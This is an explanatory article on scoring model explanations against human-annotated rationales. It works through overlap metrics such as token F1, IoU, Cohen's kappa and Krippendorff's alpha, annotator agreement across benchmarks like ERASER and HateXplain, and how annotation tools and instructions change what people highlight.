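# Human-Annotated Rationales as a Gold Standard for Evaluating Model Explanations

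## How overlap between human and model highlights is scored

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Many explanations of its predictions pick out the words that supposedly led to the label (the model rationale). To estimate whether such an explanation looks reasonable to people, researchers measure how much those words overlap with the text someone has already marked as evidence for the label (the human rationale). They seldom ask people directly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes this overlap as the common proxy for plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gathered seven text datasets with human rationales into one benchmark and proposed most of the measures used since, but did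 not claim these were the best ones.

The same pair of markings can score 0, 0.57, 0.73 or 1, depending on which established measure is used.

### Counting shared tokens

The basic measures treat a text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a rationale as a set of them. Call the human's set H and the model's set M, and let |M| stand for the number of tokens in M. Then:

- precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|, the share of the model's marks that the human also made
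- recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|, the share of the human's marks that the model also made
- token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2|M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)
- IoU (intersection over union) = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|, the tokens in both markings divided by the tokens in either

Suppose a text has 20 tokens. The human marks 6, the model marks 5, and 4 tokens are in both sets. Precision is 4/5 = 0.80, recall is 4/6 = 0.67, token F1 is 8/11 = 0.73 and IoU is 4/7 = 0.57. Reporting both F1 and IoU for a single text is pointless, because either can be calculated from the other using F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

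Precision and recall are worth considering separately when annotators did not mark everything relevant. DeYoung and colleagues point out that most of their human rationales contain enough evidence to support the label, but not necessarily all of it. A model therefore loses precision when it highlights real evidence that the annotator left unmarked. Recall is only a noisy measure of whether the model found all the evidence, except in the datasets where annotators were told to mark every piece.

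A dataset-level score also depends on how the texts are combined. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) computes F1 for each text and takes the mean. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) sums the hits, false marks and misses over all texts and computes F1 once from the totals. Suppose the dataset consists of the example above and one long document in which the model and the human both mark 20 tokens, the model marks 60 others, and it misses 40 that the human marked. The long document has an F1 of 0.29. The mean F1 of the two texts is 0.51, but the pooled F1 is 0.32, close to the long document's score, because that document supplies most of the tokens.

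### Two scores with the name IoU F1

DeYoung and colleagues consider it too harsh to require an exact match between a model's phrase and a human's, since one extra token ruins the match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They borrowed a looser criterion from computer vision, intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of tokens two spans share by the number of tokens in either. A span is an unbroken run of marked tokens, and a predicted span counts as a match if its IoU with some human span exceeds 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted spans that match, recall is the share of human spans that are matched, and IoU F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

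Jakobsen and colleagues, who compared the highlights of six demographic groups with those of 16 models, also report an IoU F1 and cite ERASER for it. Their formula is a different one. It takes the IoU of the whole marking, with all spans thrown together, gives the text a 1 if that IoU is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise, and averages over the N texts:

IoU F1 (whole marking) = (1/N) × Σ [1 if IoU ≥ 0.5, else 0]

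This score is the share of texts with an IoU of at least 0.5. It is not really an F1 score, because it is calculated without precision or recall. An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67, so the score is also the share of texts with a token F1 of at least two thirds.

The 20-token example shows how far the two can part. Its IoU is 0.57, so on the whole-marking version it earns a full 1, wherever in the text the marks lie. On the ERASER version the position of the marks decides:

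- The human marks tokens 3 to 8 and the model marks tokens 5 to 9. There is one span on each side, their IoU is 4/7, and IoU F1 is 1.
- The human marks tokens 3 to 6 and 12 to 13, and the model marks 3 to 6 and 15. One of two spans matches on each side, and IoU F1 is 0.5.
- The human marks tokens 3 to 8, and the model marks 3 to 4, 6 to 7 and 15. Each of the model's two-token spans covers only a third of the human's span, nothing matches, and IoU F1 is 0.

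Token counts are identical in all three cases, so the ERASER version partly tests whether the model highlights phrases, as people do. An attribution method, which scores each token's importance to the prediction, tends to pick out scattered single words, so it can score badly on this version even when it finds most of the right words.

Both versions share the drawback of any cut-off, which is that a small change in overlap can cause a large change in score. If the model in the example had matched 3 of the human's words instead of 4, its token F1 would have fallen from 0.73 to 0.55, but its whole-marking score would have fallen from 1 to 0.

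Both senses of IoU F1 are still in use. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses the span version. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 50% threshold in its main text, but the formula in its appendix, 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), is equivalent to token F1. It reports an IoU F1 of 0.120 and a token F1 of 0.411 for the same model. The printed formula would hardly allow that gap, so the reported figures presumably use the threshold. Comparing IoU F1 values across papers therefore requires checking how each paper computed them, and the printed formula is sometimes not enough to tell.

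### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

A model that marks all 20 tokens in the example gets a token F1 of 0.46, from a recall of 1 and a precision of 6/20, even though it has explained nothing. A model that marks five tokens at random will on average hit 1.5 of the six the human marked, for an expected F1 of 3/11, or about 0.27. An F1 of 0.3 or 0.4 can therefore reflect modest success or none.

Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, subtracts what chance would produce. It treats every token as a yes-or-no decision by both parties, including the tokens that neither marked:

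kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the human and the model agree on 4 marked and 13 unmarked tokens, so observed agreement is 17/20 = 0.85. The human marks 30% of the tokens and the model 25%. If they marked tokens independently at those rates, we would expect both to mark 0.30 × 0.25 of the tokens and both to leave 0.70 × 0.75 unmarked, for a chance agreement of 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. For the model that marks everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.30, so kappa is 0. Marking five tokens at random also gives an expected kappa of 0. Kappa is negative when observed agreement is lower than chance agreement.

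Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compare language models with human annotators using kappa rather than F1, because F1 does not account for random agreement and its baseline rises as the share of tokens that people select approaches one half. If human and model each mark a share p of the tokens independently, their expected F1 is p. The F1 expected by chance is therefore 0.5 in a dataset where both highlight half of the tokens, and 0.1 in one where both highlight a tenth. Comparing raw F1 across such datasets mixes up the quality of the explanations with the density of the highlights, whereas the kappa expected by chance is 0 in both.

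The difference between kappa and F1 depends on how much of the text is marked. When marks are rare, chance alone would produce nearly all the agreement on unmarked tokens, so kappa converges on F1. DeYoung and colleagues report a human agreement kappa of 0.618 and an F1 of 0.617 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages of about 3,600 tokens. On movie reviews, where the marks cover a much larger part of the text, the figures are 0.71 and 0.80. The case for kappa is therefore strong for short, densely marked sentences, but the choice hardly matters when only a few sentences are marked in a long article.

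If a person marks every word of a very short review, observed and chance agreement are equal whatever the model does, so kappa is 0 even for a model that misses only one word. If the model marks every word too, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Pothen* (2026), a benchmark on the origins of cultural objects, leaves kappa undefined in this case. Brandl and Eberle compute kappa for each text and then average, so such short texts can pull the mean down. An uneven split between labels also lowers kappa. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether language models follow their developers' written rules, found low values among human raters because nearly all the responses were compliant, and it relied on relative differences instead of absolute levels. A kappa of 0.4 may not represent equally good agreement on sparsely and densely marked datasets.

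### What no token count can register

Correcting for chance does not make an overlap score account for meaning. Suppose a 20-token review has the phrase "dull from start" near its beginning and "I fell asleep" near its end. The human marks the first phrase and the model marks the second. Either would justify a negative label, but token F1 is 0 and kappa is −0.18, which is worse than the score expected from random marking. Muscato and colleagues list this among the faults of token-based overlap scores, which don't give credit for equivalent evidence in different words. Opinionated prose is usually redundant, and a person who has found one good reason often stops looking for others.

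A misleading rationale can also score high. If the human marks "not worth seeing" in a 20-token text and the model marks only "worth seeing", precision is 1, token F1 is 0.80 and kappa is 0.77, even though the model's rationale points to the wrong label. All these formulas weigh every token equally, so omitting "not" lowers the score only as much as omitting "the" would. They also ignore distance, so a wrongly marked token right next to the human's highlight counts the same as one at the other end of the document.

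A kappa above 0 shows only that the model's marks are not random, because kappa's chance correction compares the model with someone who marks words at random. Even a crude rule, such as marking every adjective in a film review, would probably earn a positive kappa against most annotators.

### From graded scores to marks

Most attribution methods give each token a number, rather than the yes or no that humans give and that the scoring so far has assumed for the model too. One way to score these numbers without choosing a single cutoff is to rank the tokens by importance, move a threshold down the ranking, and record precision and recall at each step. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 if every human-marked token ranks above every unmarked one.

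Suppose the model in the 20-token example ranks the six human-marked tokens 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. The area under the precision-recall curve, computed stepwise as usual, is the mean of the precision at those ranks: (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5 + 5/8 + 6/12) / 6 = 0.82. A random ranking would average about 0.40. This random average is higher for short texts and approaches the share of marked tokens, here 0.30, as texts get longer.

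The alternative is to keep the k highest-scoring tokens and treat them as marks. The choice of k then becomes part of the result. With the same ranking as before:

| k | Shared with human | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
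| 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same model and the same token ranking. Token F1 is 0.67 whether the explanation includes the top three, six or twelve tokens, even though three tokens that all fall within the human highlight are a very different explanation from twelve that cover the whole highlight but also include other tokens. Kappa gives these two explanations different scores.

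Researchers commonly base k on the human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues use the average rationale length in each dataset when they convert graded scores into highlights for their tests of faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on). In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) set k for each text to the number of tokens in the combined human rationale, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal, as in the row for k = 6. Jakobsen and colleagues multiply the length of each sentence by the average share of tokens that a given demographic group marks, and they acknowledge that overall agreement depends on this conversion. Setting k per text gives the fairest comparison of which tokens a method prefers, but it doesn't test whether the method can identify how much evidence there is, which is also part of a good explanation.

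Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, measured how the choice of k affects agreement with human annotators. They applied six attribution methods to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators had marked about 4 of 21 tokens on average, though the number varied widely. Agreement generally rose with k, but this is partly an artefact, because all markings become alike as k nears the length of the sentence. Methods that perturb the input and measure the change in output matched people well at small k, whereas gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token's numerical representation, needed a larger k to come equally close. Fixing k at 3 may therefore give perturbation methods an advantage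 that would shrink at k = 8.

Kamp and colleagues propose setting k separately for each method and sentence. A token counts if its score is higher than that of both neighbours and above the sentence's average. Under this rule, Partition SHAP, a perturbation method, marks 4.5 tokens on average, and Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, marks 7.3. With k chosen this way, the perturbation methods and the simplest gradient method lost their lead. The neighbour rule breaks up phrases that people mark whole, but *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that a threshold on the average alone would let in clusters of redundant neighbours, raise k and inflate agreement.

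A badly chosen k can hide differences between methods. Mihaila trained a small network called ExpNet to predict human highlights from a language model's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each token as it processes the others. Mihaila compared ExpNet with established attribution methods on three datasets. ExpNet could mark any number of tokens, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number, k, set to the average rationale length in each training set. For CoLA, a collection of sentences with grammatical errors, k was 15, although people had marked only about a fifth of the tokens in the test sentences. The 15 came from training highlights produced by a language model, not by people. With k that high, the established methods marked nearly every word. Their recall was between 0.88 and 1, their precision was near 0.21, and their F1 scores were between 0.32 and 0.36,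 about what a method would score by marking everything. ExpNet's F1 was 0.47, but much of the margin may come from its ability to mark fewer words. On a ranking measure that needs no k, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and on a hate-speech dataset.

Tokenization can also change the scores, even when the highlights stay the same. People mark words, while most language models process word pieces, and a long or rare word may split into four pieces. If one of the shared words in the 20-token example splits into four, all of which count, the highlights contain 9 and 8 tokens and share 7, so token F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.82. If the word that splits is one that only the human marked, F1 falls to 0.57 and the IoU drops to 0.40, below the 0.5 threshold. Mihaila avoids this by giving each whole word the highest score among its pieces, and Jakobsen and colleagues convert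 the models' output to the format that the annotators saw.

The model's input includes some tokens that annotators never see. Brandl and Eberle found that attribution methods often gave their highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, which carry no content but matter to the model's internal processing. If these tokens stay in the ranking, they take up places in the top k that no human highlight can match. Deleting them raises the plausibility score but makes the explanation a less complete account of the model. Negative scores raise a related problem. Mihaila discards tokens with negative scores, which count against the predicted label, before picking the top k. Ranking by absolute value would keep these tokens, although annotators told to mark supporting evidence would not highlight them.

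### Baselines that make a score readable

An overlap score needs to be compared with a random baseline, which can vary widely between datasets. DeYoung and colleagues report AUPRC for random rankings ranging from 0.014 on full-text reports of clinical trials to 0.594 on short commonsense questions. LIME, a widely used perturbation method, scores 0.544 on the commonsense questions, which is worse than random. Attention weights score slightly lower on the clinical reports, at 0.506, but this is far above random, while LIME only matches random there at 0.014.

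Marking every token is a harder trivial baseline to beat on token F1 than marking tokens at random. If people mark a share p of a text, marking the same number of tokens at random scores about p, while marking everything scores 2p / (1 + p), which is always higher. At p = 0.3, random marking scores 0.30 and marking everything scores 0.46. This comparison can help check published figures. Mihaila reports a random baseline F1 on CoLA of 0.387 in one table and 0.259 in another. The lower value is more likely to be correct, because marking everything would score about 0.36, and random marking cannot be expected to beat that.

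Some well-known results look weaker when compared with random marking. Jakobsen and colleagues report an average token F1 of 0.29 between 16 models and their annotators. The annotators marked between 30% and 33% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and the models' rationales had matching lengths. Random marking would be expected to score about 0.3, or slightly less because rationale length varies from text to text, so the average model rationale was about as close to the human ones as a random selection. The study mainly compares demographic groups, and those differences also need to be checked against chance. Because the length of the model rationales followed each group's own habits, a group that highlights five percentage points more of the text would gain about 0.05 in F1 by chance alone. The average gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054.

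Agreement between people sets a reasonable upper limit for a model's score, since a model shouldn't be expected to match one annotator more closely than a second annotator does. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with highlighted words, DeYoung and colleagues find that single annotators reach an F1 of 0.80 against the majority marking. A model trained on human highlights reached 0.70, which is close to human agreement. A model that learned to select words using only the labels reached 0.38. People mark about 4 tokens per pair, and pairs average between 16 and 21 tokens by different counts, so marking every token would score between 0.32 and 0.40. The second model may therefore have learned nothing about which words people highlight. The 0.80 is also slightly generous as a ceiling, because each of the three annotators had a vote in the majority marking they were scored against. Scoring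 each person against the other two would be a stricter test.

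## How far annotators agree on which words are evidence

Scoring a model against human highlights makes sense only if a second person, given the same text and label, would highlight mostly the same words. Published kappa scores for this agreement on text datasets range from 0.36 to 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

| Dataset and task | Whose marks the researchers compared | Texts | Agreement | Reported by |
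|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, checking claims | Benchmark's team with existing marks | 24 | kappa 0.85 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| e-SNLI, sentence pairs | 3 crowd workers, each with their majority | 9,807 | kappa 0.74 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| MultiRC, reading questions | Benchmark's team with existing marks | 99 | kappa 0.73 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| Movie reviews | 2 hired annotators, each with their majority | 96 | kappa 0.71 | DeYoung and colleagues |
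| CoS-E, commonsense questions | Benchmark's team with existing marks | 100 | kappa 0.62 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 3 crowd workers, each with their majority | 199 | kappa 0.62 | DeYoung and colleagues |
| HateBRXplain, Brazilian Instagram comments | 2 experts | about 7,000 | alpha 0.62 | Muscato and colleagues |
| HateXplain, English hate speech | Up to 3 crowd workers | about 20,000 | alpha 0.49 | Muscato and colleagues |
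| RaFoLa, signs of forced labour in news | 2 annotators | 100 | IoU 0.73 | Brandl and Eberle |
| Climate-Fever, checking climate claims | 3 annotators, in pairs | 520 | kappa 0.36 | Brandl and Eberle |

DeYoung and colleagues describe all their figures as substantial agreement or better, following the usual convention for a kappa above 0.6. These figures are averages, and agreement varies a lot between texts. On CoS-E the standard deviation is 0.31, so on a fair number of questions two people's highlights must have had little in common. A seventh dataset in the benchmark, Evidence Inference, has no agreement figure. One medical professional marked each of its clinical trial reports, and the team expected such experts to agree.

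The highest and lowest figures both come from checking claims against Wikipedia, so the type of task doesn't determine how well people agree. Agreement was easier on FEVER. Its claims began as reworded Wikipedia sentences, and DeYoung and colleagues dropped those that lacked enough evidence or drew on more than one document. People also marked whole sentences, so two people who chose the same sentence agreed on every token in it. The marked sentences made up about a fifth of each document. Climate-Fever pairs real claims from the web with automatically retrieved snippets. One claim is that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or period given, and one of its snippets mentions bears but not polar bears. Annotators had to decide whether such a snippet was relevant before marking any words. They also labeled evidence as supporting or refuting the claim, so two people who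 highlighted the same words but gave them opposite labels counted as disagreeing.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the HateXplain figure

Kappa compares two annotators at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, even if different people marked different texts, and it is built on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For highlights, observed disagreement is the share of annotator pairs who differ on a token, averaged over all tokens. Expected disagreement is the chance that two judgements differ when drawn at random from all annotators' judgements on all tokens. Alpha is 1 when all markings are identical and about 0 when annotators mark at random.

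Suppose two people made the markings of the 20-token text in the previous section, one marking 6 tokens and the other 5, with 4 in common. They differ on 3 of 20 tokens, so observed disagreement is 0.15. Their 40 judgements consist of 11 marks and 29 blanks, and two drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 11 × 29 / (40 × 39) = 0.41. Alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.41 = 0.63, almost the same as kappa. The two statistics differ more when one person highlights much more than the other, because kappa uses each person's own rate of marking, while alpha pools the rates and counts the gap between them as disagreement.

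Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) report an alpha of 0.46 in *HateXplain*, which is almost certainly agreement on labels rather than highlights. The figure appears where they describe how three people sorted each post into hateful, offensive or normal, and they call it much higher than in other hate speech datasets, at least one of which has no highlights. They give no separate figure for highlights. Muscato and colleagues give 0.49 for highlights and 0.42 for labels, so 0.49 is the better figure to cite for the rationales. The two label figures, 0.46 and 0.42, differ even though both were calculated on the same public dataset.

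### Comparing people with their own majority

Measured agreement can depend more on what annotators are compared with than on which statistic is used. For e-SNLI, movie reviews and BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator's own vote.

Suppose two annotators mark 10 tokens each and 6 of those tokens are the same. Their F1 with each other is 12/20 = 0.60. With only two annotators, the majority marking consists of the 6 tokens that both marked. Against those 6, each annotator has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1, which gives a higher F1 of 0.75 for the same annotations.

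The published agreement on the movie reviews, an F1 of 0.80, seems to be inflated because each annotator was compared with the majority. Two people marked each review, so the majority was the set of tokens both had marked. Recall against that set is always 1 unless the two share no tokens. The reported average was 0.989, and this and the spread are almost exactly what we would see if the annotators shared nothing on one review out of 96. Average precision was 0.693. Precision here is the share of one person's marks that the other also made, so the average F1 between the two people can't have been above 0.69.

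With three annotators, it is possible to work back to a rough pairwise figure. On e-SNLI, average recall against the majority was 0.853 and precision was 0.812. Imagine 100 majority tokens, each marked by two or three people:

- A recall of 0.853 means that the three people made 256 of 300 possible marks on these tokens, so all three marked 56 of them and two people marked the other 44.
- A precision of 0.812 means that they made 315 marks in total, 59 of them on tokens that nobody else marked.
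- The three possible pairs of annotators share 3 × 56 + 44 = 212 tokens between them, and pairwise F1 is 212/315 = 0.67.

The figure of 0.67 is only an estimate, because it treats averages over thousands of sentence pairs as if they came from one text, but it is well below the published 0.80. The same calculation for BoolQ gives about 0.40, compared with a published F1 of 0.62.

Kappa doesn't correct for this. If three people each mark a quarter of the tokens at random, the expected kappa between any two of them is 0, but between each person and the majority of the three it is 0.43. The figures for FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E avoid this problem because members of the benchmark's team marked the texts again and compared their marks with the existing ones. But people who build a benchmark aren't typical annotators, and FEVER's 0.85 is based on only 24 documents.

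### Agreement on labels without agreement on words

In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) tested whether people who agree on the label also agree on the evidence. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had 48 people annotate 122 sentence pairs, with at least 10 people per pair. Each person chose one or more labels, explained the choice in writing and highlighted the words that mattered most to the explanation.

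The mean alpha for highlights was 0.22. Among people who had chosen the same label or labels, it was only slightly higher, between 0.25 and 0.31. Ordinary sentence pairs would probably give higher figures, because 110 of the 122 pairs came from an earlier study of why people disagree on this task. But agreement on highlights could be low even when everyone chose the same label. Everyone agreed that "A cause for fan excitement can be wrecks" follows from a sentence about wrecks causing fan excitement, yet alpha for the highlights was 0.08. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of sentiment by Sullivan and colleagues in which alpha was close to 1 for the labels and 0.3 for the highlights.

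Annotators can also highlight the same words but choose different labels. In one pair, the first sentence is about a "metaphor" devised by a manipulator and the second is about a "simile" created by the manipulator. Three people highlighted exactly those two words and gave three different labels. One reasoned that every metaphor is a simile, so the second sentence follows. Another thought the manipulator might have created a simile as well, and the third thought the second sentence was false because the two are different figures of speech. Alpha for the highlights on this pair was 0.43, about twice the average, although the labels split almost evenly. A model that marked "metaphor" and "simile" would match these three people's highlights perfectly whichever label it predicted.

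### Why two people mark different words

Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness. In Jiang and colleagues' data, people's written explanations mention only 57% of the words they highlighted, partly because many highlighted a whole clause and then discussed a word or two of it. Screening often doesn't catch this. Mathew and colleagues kept 253 of 621 workers after a pilot that tested how well they labelled posts but included no highlighting.

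People can also pick the same evidence but mark different boundaries. If one person marks "a complete waste of time" and another marks "waste", they have the same reason in mind, but their F1 is 0.33. These differences lower F1 most when highlights are short. An e-SNLI highlight averages fewer than two tokens, and adding one word to a one-word highlight cuts F1 from 1 to 0.67. In BoolQ, where a marked passage is about 110 tokens long, an extra word makes almost no difference.

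Long texts often contain more evidence than an annotator needs to justify a label. Suppose a film review has twelve equally long passages that would each justify its label, and two careful annotators each pick four at random. On average they will share 1.3 passages, for an expected F1 of 0.33, though neither has made a mistake. Exhaustive annotation, in which annotators mark all the evidence, should remove this source of disagreement if they find it all.

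The last source is harder to remove, because people reach the same label by different reasoning. *LITEX* (2025) sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI sentence pairs, each with a fixed label and three written explanations, into eight types of reasoning. Some explanations depend on the meaning of a word, for example, while others cite missing information or rely on knowledge of the world. For 61% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one type. Different reasoning often leads to different highlights. People who argued that the second sentence added something new marked very little in the first, whereas those who argued that one sentence rephrased the other marked long stretches of both. Sometimes, though, people highlight the same words for different reasons. Two people marked "sweatshirt" and "tank top" in the same pair, one because people don't usually wear them together and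 the other because nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

The same team showed two new annotators both the label and an existing written explanation for 201 items and had them highlight words, which comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning. The two annotators' IoU with each other was 0.89. The pairwise F1 of 0.67 estimated above for the original e-SNLI workers corresponds to an IoU of about 0.5. The two figures come from different people and sentence pairs, but the gap suggests that much of the original disagreement was about why the label was right, and less was about which words express a given reason.

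The two new annotators' highlights had IoUs of only 0.66 and 0.71 with the original e-SNLI highlights. Different reasoning can hardly explain this, since the new annotators were working from the original workers' own explanations. The remaining possible causes are disagreement about where highlights should start and end, carelessness, and habits that the new annotators shared with each other but not with the original workers, perhaps because of their instructions. An agreement of 0.89 within one small team is therefore a poor guide to how well another team would reproduce its highlights.

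Annotators can have strong individual habits of reasoning. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same eight types to explanations written by people who had chosen their own labels, with four annotators in each of two datasets. People who used the same type of reasoning usually chose the same label, but people who chose the same label often reasoned differently. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, even when all four annotators agreed on the label, 38% of the possible pairs of explanations used different types of reasoning. One annotator relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, and two others did so in 20% and 16%. Hong and colleagues didn't analyse highlights, but such habits probably affect those too, given the link between reasoning and highlight length in *LITEX*. Many projects recruit only people who agree on labels, but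 this won't ensure that their reasons match.

When people disagree on the label, their highlights may differ even more. Muscato and colleagues reproduce a HateXplain post attacking refugees and liberals. Two annotators called it hate speech, and the IoU between their highlights is 0.83. The third called it merely offensive, was the only one to highlight "idiot", and had an IoU of 0.56 with one of the others and 0.44 with the other. The collection procedure may have made such mismatches more common, because Mathew and colleagues couldn't always get the people who had labelled a post to highlight it, so some workers may have had to justify a label they disagreed with.

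Of these sources of disagreement, only carelessness is clearly an error. An annotator who marks a different but equally good passage, or reasons differently, supplies valid evidence that a single reference leaves out. An agreement figure combines all these sources, so a kappa of 0.5 could come from careless annotation of an easy task or careful annotation of a task with many right answers.

### What agreement implies for a model's best score

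Agreement between people is a fair benchmark for a model, but it isn't a strict limit. A model that predicts what people in general tend to mark can match every annotator better than they match one another. If two annotators mark 10 tokens each and share 6, their F1 with each other is 0.60. A model that marks all 14 tokens that either of them marked has an F1 of 20/24 = 0.83 against each.

On HateXplain, a model may already match the human reference more closely than annotators match each other. Muscato and colleagues report an IoU between annotators of 0.35. (They label both of their agreement figures HateBRXplain, but the lower one evidently belongs to HateXplain.) If 0.35 is an average over pairs of annotators, it corresponds to a token F1 of at most 0.52. The best model in their comparison, which they trained to direct its attention to the words people had highlighted, had a token F1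 of 0.68 against the human reference. This doesn't show that the model is better than people at finding evidence of hate speech. The reference combines several people's marks, which reduces the effect of individual differences, and the model could learn the common pattern from thousands of examples.

A combined reference depends on who happened to take part. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would mark a certain word. A majority of three annotators will include it 65% of the time, so a model that perfectly predicted what most people would mark would be scored as wrong on about a third of such words. With nine annotators, this would still happen 27% of the time. On texts with many disputed words, two models whose scores differ by a few hundredths might well swap ranks if the researchers recruited three other people.

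### Why high agreement is not validity

Researchers who find low agreement often try to raise it. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) collected highlights for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, with three annotators per language. Agreement in the first rounds was between 61% and 80%, which the researchers considered too low. They held further guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the posts again, after which the overall kappa was between 0.81 and 0.85.

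The extra guidance may have made the annotators better at recognising evidence, or it may have taught them a shared convention about what to mark. We would expect either to raise kappa, so telling them apart would require a measure other than agreement, such as a test of whether new readers can work out the label from the highlighted words alone.

Texts with nothing to mark can also account for part of a high kappa. About two thirds of the Hindi posts are not hateful, and Rehman and colleagues treat every token in them as unmarked. Including these posts in the calculation would raise kappa. In the 20-token example, adding 40 tokens that both people leave blank raises it from 0.63 to 0.70, even though the two agree no better on the evidence.

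Strict instructions can lead annotators to agree almost perfectly on the wrong words. The writer of one HateXplain post says that girls are now joining the Boy Scouts and had better be there to bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". When Muscato and colleagues showed five people a model's highlights for this post, their plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale. Two annotators told to mark only slurs and insults would have agreed completely, because neither would have marked any words, but they would have missed what is offensive about the post.

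## How instructions and marking tools change what annotators highlight

The tool that people use to mark words can affect their highlights more than the wording of the instructions does. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues tested both on 332 people in *Explaining Why* (2022). Each person labelled the same ten film reviews as positive or negative, then selected words that supported the label. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the task and compared 18 people per version.

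Six versions of the task differed mainly in their instructions. One asked for "the most important words and phrases", another for "ALL words and phrases" that suggested the label, and another for words that would suggest the same label in other reviews. The median person highlighted between 8.7% and 13.4% of the text, depending on the version, but these differences weren't statistically significant. People also chose much the same words in each version, and the number of people who highlighted each word correlated at 0.91 to 0.95 between versions.

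Changing the tool had a much larger effect. With the standard tool, people could click on single words or drag the cursor across a phrase, and the median person highlighted 14.2% of the text. The median fell to 5.7% when people had to click each word separately, and to 4.5% when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". Adjectives made up 17% of the highlighted words with dragging, but 37% when people could only click and the instructions mentioned only words. A model that picks out adjectives would therefore match the highlights from the click-only tool better, even though everyone read the same reviews and nearly always agreed on the labels.

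The study covers one task and ten reviews, and 18 people per version is too few to rule out small effects of wording. In most datasets, differences between individuals would hide such effects. When the researchers sampled only three people from each version, the correlation between versions fell to about 0.6.

### One sentence under three sets of conditions

One review begins, "This has to be the worst movie I have seen." All participants labelled it negative. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each version marked the key words.

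| Tool and request | "worst" | "movie" | All of "worst movie I have seen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag or click, "words and phrases" | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Click only, "words and phrases" | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Click only, "words" | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Everyone marked "worst", so the conditions mainly affected how much context people added. This difference in context is enough to reverse a ranking of explanation methods. For example, if one method picks out the five-word phrase and another picks out only "worst", their token F1 scores are 1 and 0.33 against an annotator who dragged across the whole phrase. The scores are reversed against an annotator who clicked only on "worst".

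The same review ends by saying the only reason to watch the film would be if all other movies and television "had been destroyed". With dragging, six people marked "destroyed", mostly as part of a long stretch of the sentence. In the two click-only versions, 12 and 11 people marked it, mostly on its own. The word isn't evidence about the film without the rest of the joke, so the click-only highlights contain a negative-sounding word instead of the evidence.

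### Enough evidence or all of it

Sullivan and colleagues found no clear difference between asking annotators for the most important words and asking for all the important ones, but annotators can highlight much more text when the whole task is designed around finding all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues hired new annotators to mark all the evidence in film reviews that already had partial highlights. In the validation data, the exhaustive highlights covered 19.1% of the text, compared with 7.5% for the original ones. The new annotators marked more passages (about 12 per review instead of 8) and longer ones (13 tokens on average instead of 7). In clinical trial reports, coverage rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. Annotators marked five passages per question instead of 1.3, and the passages stayed about the same length.

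If the exhaustive film-review highlights include all the original ones, a model that reproduced the exhaustive set perfectly would have a token F1 of only about 0.56 against the originals.

Several differences between the studies may explain why "ALL" had so little effect in the experiment by Sullivan and colleagues. Their participants received a fixed payment and one line of instructions, whereas DeYoung and colleagues paid film-review annotators by the hour and checked some of their work against the researchers' own highlights. The original and exhaustive highlights also came from different people, so the request may not explain the whole increase.

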